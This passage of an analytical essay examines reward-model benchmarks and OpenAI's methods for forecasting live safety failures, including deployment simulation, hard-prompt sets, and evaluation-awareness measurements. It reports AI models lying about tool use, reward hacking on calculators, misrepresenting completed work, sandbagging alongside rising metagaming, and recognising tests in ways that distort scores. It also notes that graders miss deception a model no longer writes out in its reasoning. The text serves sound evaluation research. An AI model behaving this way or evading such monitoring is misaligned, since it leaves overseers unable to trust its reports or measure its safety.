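Disagreements can still measure the difference between two reward models exactly. Let *d* be the share of pairs in the target distribution on which A and B disagree, and let *s* be the share of those disagreements in which A matches the label. Where A and B agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these pairs add the same amount to both accuracies. The whole difference comes from the disagreements:

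accuracy of A − accuracy of B = *d* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)] = *d*(2*s* − 1)

Suppose two reward models, A and B, disagree on 10% of pairs. If A matches the label in 75% of the disagreements and B in 25%, then A is 5 percentage points more accurate across all pairs. On a test made up only of the disagreements, A would appear 50 points more accurate.

The disagreements provide almost no information about how accurate either reward model is. The other 90% of pairs have no labels, and both reward models could be right on all of them or on none. A's accuracy could be anywhere from 7.5% to 97.5%, and B's would be 5 points lower.

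Comparing the two reward models, though, takes far fewer labels when only their disagreements are labelled. The evaluator can measure *d* without labels by running both models on a random sample of pairs from the target distribution. Once *d* is known, 400 labelled disagreements give the 5-point difference a standard error of about 0.4 points. Labelling randomly chosen pairs would take about 5,200 labels for the same precision.

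### Why the largest discrepancies are a poor sample

The formula requires a random sample of the disagreements, but the competition selects the most extreme ones. Suppose two reward models, A and B, disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the judge sees only ten of those. A is right on 750 of the 1,000 but occasionally makes a huge mistake on a long computer program, and these mistakes fill nine of the ten places. A then wins only one of the ten cases, so the formula puts its accuracy 8 percentage points below B's, when it is actually 5 points higher.

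Selection by discrepancy also depends on the spacing of a reward model's scores, which has no effect on pairwise accuracy. Each model's scores are rescaled using its highest and lowest scores in the pool. Suppose that nearly all of reward model A's scores lie between −5 and 5, but one response got −45, while all of reward model B's scores lie between −5 and 5. After rescaling, a 10-point difference between two scores becomes 0.2 for A and 1 for B. The pairs with the greatest discrepancy will then mostly be those on which B has the strongest preferences. If B is usually right when its preference is strong, it will win most of these cases because of A's single outlying score.

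Luo and colleagues' ranking stayed much the same in five runs with different prompts and responses, and five pairs per contest gave nearly the same order as 100. When they drew ten pairs per contest at random, the ranking varied far more. This is evidence of precision, but a biased selection rule can produce the same wrong ranking every time. The random draws also came from all pairs, so with a disagreement rate of 10%, only about one in ten would have been contested. Ten random *disagreements* per contest would have been a fairer comparison. An evaluator who wants extra extreme cases can sample them with known probabilities and weight each case by the inverse of its probability of selection.

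Other evidence makes it doubtful that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is the worst of the ten. Its developers report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) that it beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which response suits the style a prompt asks for. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly on that test, two points behind the best of 24 systems, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was seventh in the competition.

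One possible explanation is that the reward models treat answer length differently. Luo and colleagues list a preference for short answers among the faults they found. In one of their examples, about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, both answers correctly explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, but a Skywork reward model scored the shorter answer higher and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. If the newer Skywork models and their rivals consistently score length differently, picking the largest discrepancies would fill the test with disagreements about length, and the judge's own preference about length would decide the results. This is a guess, but the competition's results can't rule it out.

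Contested pairs may be more useful for training. When Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of them, its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score on spotting off-topic answers fell by 5.4 points.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Suppose a reward model ranks 5% of pairs wrongly and, independently, 5% of the labels are wrong. The reward model appears to fail when exactly one of the two is wrong:

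- reward model wrong, label right: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- reward model right, label wrong: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

Half of the apparent failures are therefore label errors. When the reward model and the label are both wrong, they match, so the pair counts as a success. If someone collected these failures into a hard-case set without checking the labels, a perfect reward model would score 50% on it.

Independent label errors do less harm in a comparison of two reward models. If a share *ℓ* of the labels on contested pairs is wrong, the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*ℓ*. A true difference of 5 points becomes 4.5 points with 5% label errors and 2 points with 30%, but the better reward model stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Errors that favor one reward model can reverse the order. For example, a judge biased toward long answers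 will raise the measured accuracy of a reward model with the same bias.

The number of wrong labels depends on the kind of pair. Luo and colleagues had three researchers vote on 200 of the contested pairs, and three language model judges matched the majority on 92.5% to 94.5% of them. So the most extreme disagreements between reward models were often fairly clear to people. But a majority vote doesn't show how often the researchers disagreed, and specialists in language technology may not share ordinary users' preferences.

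Ordinary users' votes are much harder to predict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested many language models as judges on PPE-Preference, a set of human preferences from a public site where people compare chatbots. Most matched between 60% and 70% of the labels. Gemini 3 Pro matched 62.7%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, matched 61.5%. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the same two models scored 92.0% and 87.8%. The labels in PPE-Preference are probably limiting the scores, since a leading model does barely better there than a small one.

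Some of this disagreement reflects differences between users rather than error. Zhou and Li point out that users want different things from the same request, such as a technical or a lay explanation, so a label may be right for one user and wrong for another. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual preferences, reports that its scores predict results in use significantly better than other benchmarks do.

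Genuine labelling mistakes are common too. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million labelled pairs, mostly from public datasets, and discarded 14 million of them during curation. They then reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%. If most of the original labels had been right, reversing them should have made the reward model worse.

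Liu and colleagues also measured how much careful labelling helps. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools, the improvement was 3.2 points.

### How RewardBench 2 was built

Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865 after checking and filtering. About 70% are requests that users had sent to chatbots and that the researchers had not published before. Most prompts come with one acceptable response and three unacceptable ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it gives the acceptable one the highest score, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

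In the factual part, GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of cases in which the two judges disagreed. This filter removes contested cases, the opposite of the selection in the discrepancy competition. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test probably became easier. For example, a reward model that scored 85% on the remaining cases and would have scored 50% on the discarded ones would score 74.5% on the full set.

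Some of the unacceptable responses are artificial. For some factual prompts, the researchers told a model to insert subtle errors, and they found that reward models detected these more easily than natural errors. They made off-topic responses by having a model answer a slightly altered prompt. They also left out safety questions that reasonable people might disagree on.

The overall score of 84.1% is a plain average of six parts, not the share of everyday pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Each of the 102 prompts with several good answers therefore counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 prompts about staying on topic. Choosing among four responses is also harder than choosing between two. The leading reward model got 77.6% of the mathematics prompts right. It ranked 77.6% of the underlying pairs correctly if it got all three pairs wrong in every prompt it missed, and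 92.5% if it got only one wrong. On RMGAP, Zhou and Li report that the best reward model ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and found the best of four responses 49.2% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, the second figure would be about 34%, so they tend to fall on the same prompts.

### What a reward model meets in deployment

A reward model's target distribution depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-*N* selection, a language model writes *N* responses to a user's prompt and the reward model picks one. The target distribution consists of users' prompts, each with a set of responses from that language model. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses by a model in training, called the policy, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The target distribution then consists of the training prompts with responses from the policy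 at that point in training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses can mislead. They trained five reward models for a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. The reward model trained only on the public dataset ranked more of that dataset's pairs correctly than the one trained only on the policy's responses (76.2% against 63.0%), but fewer of the pairs written by the policy (58.7% against 66.0%).

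Training also changes the target. Developers typically maximise the average reward minus *λ* times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If training ran all the way to the optimum, the new probability of a response *y* would be proportional to

(starting probability of *y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*λ*)

where *r(y)* is its reward. Suppose the policy starts with a 1-in-100,000 chance of writing a certain kind of bad response, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 0.5 higher than everything else. With *λ* = 0.05, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy would end up writing the bad response 18% of the time. A test of 1,000 pairs from the starting policy would have had a 98% chance of containing no example of it. Developers usually stop training long before the optimum, partly for this reason, but every step moves the policy towards responses that the reward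 model overrates. Best-of-N selection has a milder version of the same problem, because the highest of *N* scores is subject to the winner's curse.

Even perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses doesn't guarantee fast learning, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues prove that training must be slow if the scores of a policy's likely responses have low variance. The minimum time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. In their experiment, another reward model stood in for true human preferences. Compressing its scores without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, which improved the policy more slowly than reward models that were right on only about two thirds of the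 policy's pairs. With longer training, the less accurate reward models can lose this advantage, as the policy's true quality levels off or falls.

When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the best one depended on the policy. For best-of-N selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Benchmark scores and results in use

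Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts both uses. For best-of-N selection, they used an open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks, then had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. This correlation is strong partly because of the setup. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The researchers had also tried generating the responses with stronger models, but rejected those models because too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice to matter much. The correlation would probably be weaker for a developer choosing among a strong model's responses.

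They also used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Four of the reward models show the pattern:

| Reward model's base | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
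| Tulu 3 8B SFT, other settings | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, very low accuracy | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score was the best at choosing among responses and almost useless for PPO training. The very bad reward models did score low, but among models that shared the policy's lineage and had similar training prompts, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 produced nearly the same PPO results. Across all 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7, mainly because the top scorers came from a different lineage.

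Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct count as different lineages even though they share a base model and differ only in later training. Reward models trained on a different collection of prompts also did worse, though by less. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the published reward model directly. The evidence on lineage is fairly thin, with only three reward models based on Llama Instruct and one policy.

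Lai and colleagues found a similar gap between test scores and training results. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, although its reward rose steadily in both cases. Both reward models write out reasons before choosing. When Lai and colleagues compared these with reference explanations, they found unsound reasons for 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. If a reward model picks the right response because of its bullet points, a policy trained with it will learn to write bullet points. But Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, which may explain part of the difference in training results.

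Ranking errors also don't all matter equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response, accurate rewards keep it writing that response for a long time, while wrongly scoring that response −1 makes the policy move directly to the best one.

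Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, and also tried versions of accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. These versions usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but none reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

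## Scores on hard prompts compared with failure rates in live use

Comparing a hard-case score with a deployment failure rate requires measuring both for the same model, which usually only the company that runs the model can do. OpenAI did this in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The paper compares scores on Challenging Prompts, real conversations on which earlier models had failed, with failure rates measured after releases in the GPT-5 series. (OpenAI's system cards call these sets Production Benchmarks.) It also tests a second forecasting method, deployment simulation, which uses a random sample of traffic. Both methods start from real conversations, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of choosing hard ones.

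### How deployment simulation works

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from recent conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They deleted everything after each chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They then ran an automated audit on the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet. For each kind they did track, they used a fixed grader, which was GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions. The forecast was the share of replies that the grader flagged. After the release, they ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the results with the forecasts.

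The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops as the user and the new model respond to each other. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations. About 200,000 came from each of the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August 2025 and January 2026, and the other 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories, of which eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine concern misaligned behavior, such as lying about tools, or signs that the model suspects a test. Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, meaning that the team fixed them before any member had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts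 for the earlier releases were retrospective.

### Which failures became more common

Across nine categories and three changes of model, the simulation correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the hard prompts seven times.

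The hard prompts' score of seven out of 13, which is close to chance, slightly understates how well they predict changes in the production rate. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where none of the models failed on any hard prompt. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change, while the production rate moved by factors of 2.5 to 18. Without extremism, the hard prompts were right in seven cases out of ten and the simulation in nine. This gap is much smaller, and with so few cases it could be partly luck.

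In the other three misses, the failure rate on the hard prompts moved in the opposite direction from the production rate. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the hard sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, a change the simulation also predicted incorrectly.

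OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave readers at the time a better impression of the model than its performance in live use justified. Based on the hard prompts, it concluded that GPT-5.4 was generally on par with GPT-5.2, with significant improvements on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. The failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero on the hard prompts but by only 14% in production. Hateful output more than doubled in production, and extremist output rose more than fivefold from a very low level.

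### Why no constant correction works

The figures for GPT-5.4 show that dividing every hard-prompt score by one fixed factor would not give the production rates:

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio of the two rates | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (gore) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
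| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

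An evaluator who calculated the ratio of the hard-prompt failure rate to the live failure rate for violence, then applied it to sexual content, would expect about 5 failures per 100,000 replies, a twentieth of the real rate. No ratio would work for non-violent wrongdoing, because the failure rate was zero on hard prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 replies in live use.

A separate constant for each category doesn't work either, because the ratio changes from model to model. For hate, it was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, failures on the hard prompts fell by half, from 11.7% to 5.7%, while the failure rate in production more than tripled, from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000.

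The failure rate on hard prompts is a share of prompts that all concern the category in question, while the rate in live use is a share of all replies, most of which are about something else. The ratio between them therefore reflects both the difficulty of the prompts and the rarity of the topic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If the same held for users of GPT-5.4, and all 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies came in reply to such messages, the failure rate there would be about 7%, which is higher than the 1.3% on the hard prompts. This comparison is very rough, since the two estimates come from different models and dates and some flagged replies may be false alarms, but the rarity of the topic could account for the entire factor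 of 350.

### Turning hard-prompt scores into forecasts

To give the hard prompts a fair chance, Williams and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction for each category. If *x* is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* its production rate, they assumed that

log *q* = α log *x* + β, which is the same as *q* = e^β × *x*^α

and chose α and β to fit the three earlier models as closely as possible. An exponent α of 1 would mean that the production rate is a constant fraction of the hard-prompt rate, and an exponent of 0 that the hard prompts carry no information about it. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers replaced each count of *K* failures in *N* cases with the rate (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

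The published rates imply exponents far from 1 in most categories. They range from about 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing through 0.16 for hate to −0.96 for sexual content, excluding extremism, where the failure rate on the hard prompts never varied. A negative exponent means that models that failed more often on the hard prompts failed less often in live use. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the hard sexual prompts than any of the earlier models, so the formula predicted a production rate of 53.9, half the real one. A negative exponent could easily be due to chance when two numbers are estimated from three models, but a developer has few earlier models to learn from.

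For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave better forecasts than the hard prompts in six of the nine categories. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for the simulation and 1.9 for the hard prompts, a modest difference. The hard prompts did far worse in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had passed all of them, with forecasts 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 times too low for extremism. The simulation did better in only four of the other seven categories. A hard-case set is therefore least reliable for forecasting once the model no longer fails on it.

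### Corrections made after the outcomes were known

The researchers registered their forecasts and tests publicly, and the results changed as they revised them:

| Version of the forecasts | Categories where simulation beat hard prompts | *p*-value | Categories where simulation beat the previous model's rate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, first registration | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
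| April 20, better simulation, outcomes unseen | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

Each forecast rate *p* got a score based on how probable it made the observed count. With *K* flagged replies out of *N*, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The test takes the difference in scores between the two methods in every category and averages it. It then recalculates the average for every possible way of reversing the signs of the differences. With nine categories there are 512 ways, and in the final version 24 of them favored the simulation at least as much as the real data did, hence 0.047.

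The first correction fixed a programming error in the hard-prompt forecasts, which made them more accurate. The second changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the researchers had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error had made the previous model's rate seem a much worse predictor than it was. Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method, so it is hard to suspect them of adjusting the analysis to get the answer they wanted. They say the final comparison with hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, although its *p*-value is below 0.05. The April comparison was blind but used faulty competing forecasts, and the first set of forecasts didn't reach significance.

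### The previous model's rate as a forecast

A developer could also skip both methods and assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The scoring rule gives the most weight to common failures, so a few categories largely decided the result. Lying about tools tripled from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 198.2. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127.2, but the true rate was 322.3, and GPT-5.2's old rate was much closer to it. The simulation also forecast a fall in calculator hacking, which instead tripled from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. This was the 21-fold miss that came mainly from the replay environment. The researchers suspect the main cause of such errors was a difference between the software that generated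 the simulated replies and the software serving real users, and they say they have since fixed it.

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates how good the forecasts are, because fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, and GPT-5.2's old rates do nearly as well, at about 0.87.

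Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where it matters, beating last month's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, selecting these categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in all of them. Nobody knows before the release which categories they will be. The better argument for the simulation is that it can warn of a change, which last month's rate cannot do.

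### When hard cases misstate an improvement

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to users in mental or emotional distress. It estimated how much failures had fallen in production traffic and also reported results on hard conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores for two of the three areas.

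| Area | Fall in production failures, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall on hard conversations, automatic grading, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall on hard conversations, clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 90% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 95% | 42% |

On the hard mental health conversations, failures dropped from 72.7% to 7.4%. For every 100 failures of the old model, the new one had about 10 on the hard set and about 35 in production. For emotional reliance, the figures were about 5 and 20. In both areas, applying the hard set's improvement to production would have predicted less than a third of the failures that remained there. This is probably because a set built from existing models' failures gives the old model an unusually poor starting score,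 and work aimed at the known failures fixes those first.

Self-harm doesn't follow the pattern, but the comparison is less reliable because the production figure includes safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. Some of the 65% reduction may therefore not come from the model's own replies. The result also depends on which hard set is used. Failures fell by 47% and 44% on the two self-harm sets in the addendum.

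The clinicians' ratings can't show which of the other two columns is right, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with August's GPT-5. They also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses. OpenAI warns that conversations of this kind are so rare that small differences in how it detects them can change the production estimates a lot.

Hard prompts and simulated traffic again gave different results in July 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. Failures on the hard sexual prompts fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, but the traffic simulation forecast a 40% increase in these failures in live use. In long conversations with a simulated user designed to cause trouble, mental health failures fell from 18.0% of messages to 0.9%, a factor of 20, while the traffic simulation forecast a fall of about 40%.

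Some of these differences may be noise. Failures on the hard gore prompts rose from 20.0% to 29.2%, while the simulation showed no significant change. All seven gore scores in the card are consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If that was the size of the set, failures rose from 13 to 19, which could be chance. The simulation's figures are also only forecasts. OpenAI had changed its method so much since the previous card that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened.

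### Tests that models recognize

Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a score in a way that reweighting can't correct.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a transcript came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and looked for metagaming. OpenAI researchers define metagaming as reasoning about how a scenario is rewarded or overseen, rather than about the task itself. A model can do this without believing it is in a test.

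| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Scheming tests | Tests of cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row is the least informative about behavior. The copies mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The 26.8% pools 15 tests, but one of them, about sabotaging safety research, supplied around 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the others, the model never mentioned being tested.

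The evidence is mixed on whether awareness makes models look safer than they are, which is a common worry. During one stage of o3's training, OpenAI researchers saw metagaming increase in many alignment tests while misaligned actions stayed frequent or became more frequent. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between the end of that stage and the released model, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model that reasons about the grader may also guess wrongly about what the grader wants. An evaluator who finds a high rate of awareness therefore knows that the score is unreliable, but not which way to adjust it.

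Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the Challenging Prompts gave poor forecasts. OpenAI says evaluation awareness isn't a problem in its tests drawn from production traffic. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure awareness on the Challenging Prompts.

Keeping a simulation realistic is much harder for agents, which are models that work through a task by using tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had little information, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time,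 a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, and the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. They had tuned the simulator against that judge over eight rounds, so a new judge might spot the simulated continuations more often.

In simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of two later models, GPT-6 Astra (9.6% of cases) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2.8%), compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several different models had produced the original traffic, so differences between the models, rather than the simulation, may explain part of the gap. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol in these tasks. The reduction was 57% in tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, so stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness might.

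When the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehavior it observed to be weak evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

### Forecasts from public conversations

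Outside researchers have no access to a company's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could be used instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, contributed by people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return. They randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

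WildChat is a poor match for current traffic. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. But they weren't chosen because a model had failed on them, so there is less reason to expect the mismatch to correlate with failure. Forecasts based on WildChat were rough but usable. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in production, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote those conversations.

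Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but too imprecise for most finer comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories they associate most with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for misaligned behavior as a whole, unless the two averages were calculated differently. Larger errors in these categories still make sense, because short chats from 2023 contain little of the tool use in which such failures arise.

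Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of categories. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial multi-turn conversations designed to draw out serious misbehavior such as deception or resistance to oversight. Although the WildChat prompts came from ordinary chats, the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

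The optimistic explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general tendency to behave safely, which also governs how it acts when the stakes are high. If so, easily run tests on everyday chats would provide some evidence about behavior in dangerous situations. The more cautious explanation is that everyday failures dominate Petri's overall score too, because a model that makes things up or complies too readily will lose points in almost any scenario. Petri's ranking would then largely reflect general quality, and the agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious categories alone would help to decide.

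The spread in the models' ages may also have made agreement easier. Newer models generally do better under both methods, and any two reasonable measures will give similar rankings when the models differ a lot. The filtered language tests scrambled the order of models that were close together, which are harder to rank. Two smaller doubts are that Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates, and that an OpenAI model judged other OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

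### Where the evidence runs out

All of these comparisons with production come from one company, and the main study covers only the reasoning versions of its GPT-5 models in a filtered part of ChatGPT traffic. A company with different users, or a different way of collecting hard prompts, could get quite different ratios. The researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

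The accuracy figures also measure agreement between two sets of automatic grades. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, which is sensible because a change of grader could look like a change in behavior. But if a grader misses half of all failures in both the simulation and production, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates. The graders for misaligned behavior rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss deception that a model no longer spells out there.

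Even a large audit can miss the rarest failures. After the release of GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 samples found no new kind of misbehavior. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds, the researchers could rule out with 95% confidence any new kind with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000. They assumed that the audit would catch any failure that appeared at least ten times. A failure at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only about 0.5%. The threshold is not far below some rates they were already tracking, such as 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm. Only one known case, calculator hacking, provides a check on whether the audit catches what it should. Larger samples would lower the threshold slowly, so the researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it.

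## What red-team success rates and clean results support

Replaying recent conversations shows how a model responds to ordinary users. Attackers send only a small part of that traffic and choose their inputs by looking for weaknesses, so developers study attacks separately through red-teaming. A red team usually reports either an attack success rate or a clean result, meaning nothing it tried produced a harmful output.

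### What an attack success rate depends on

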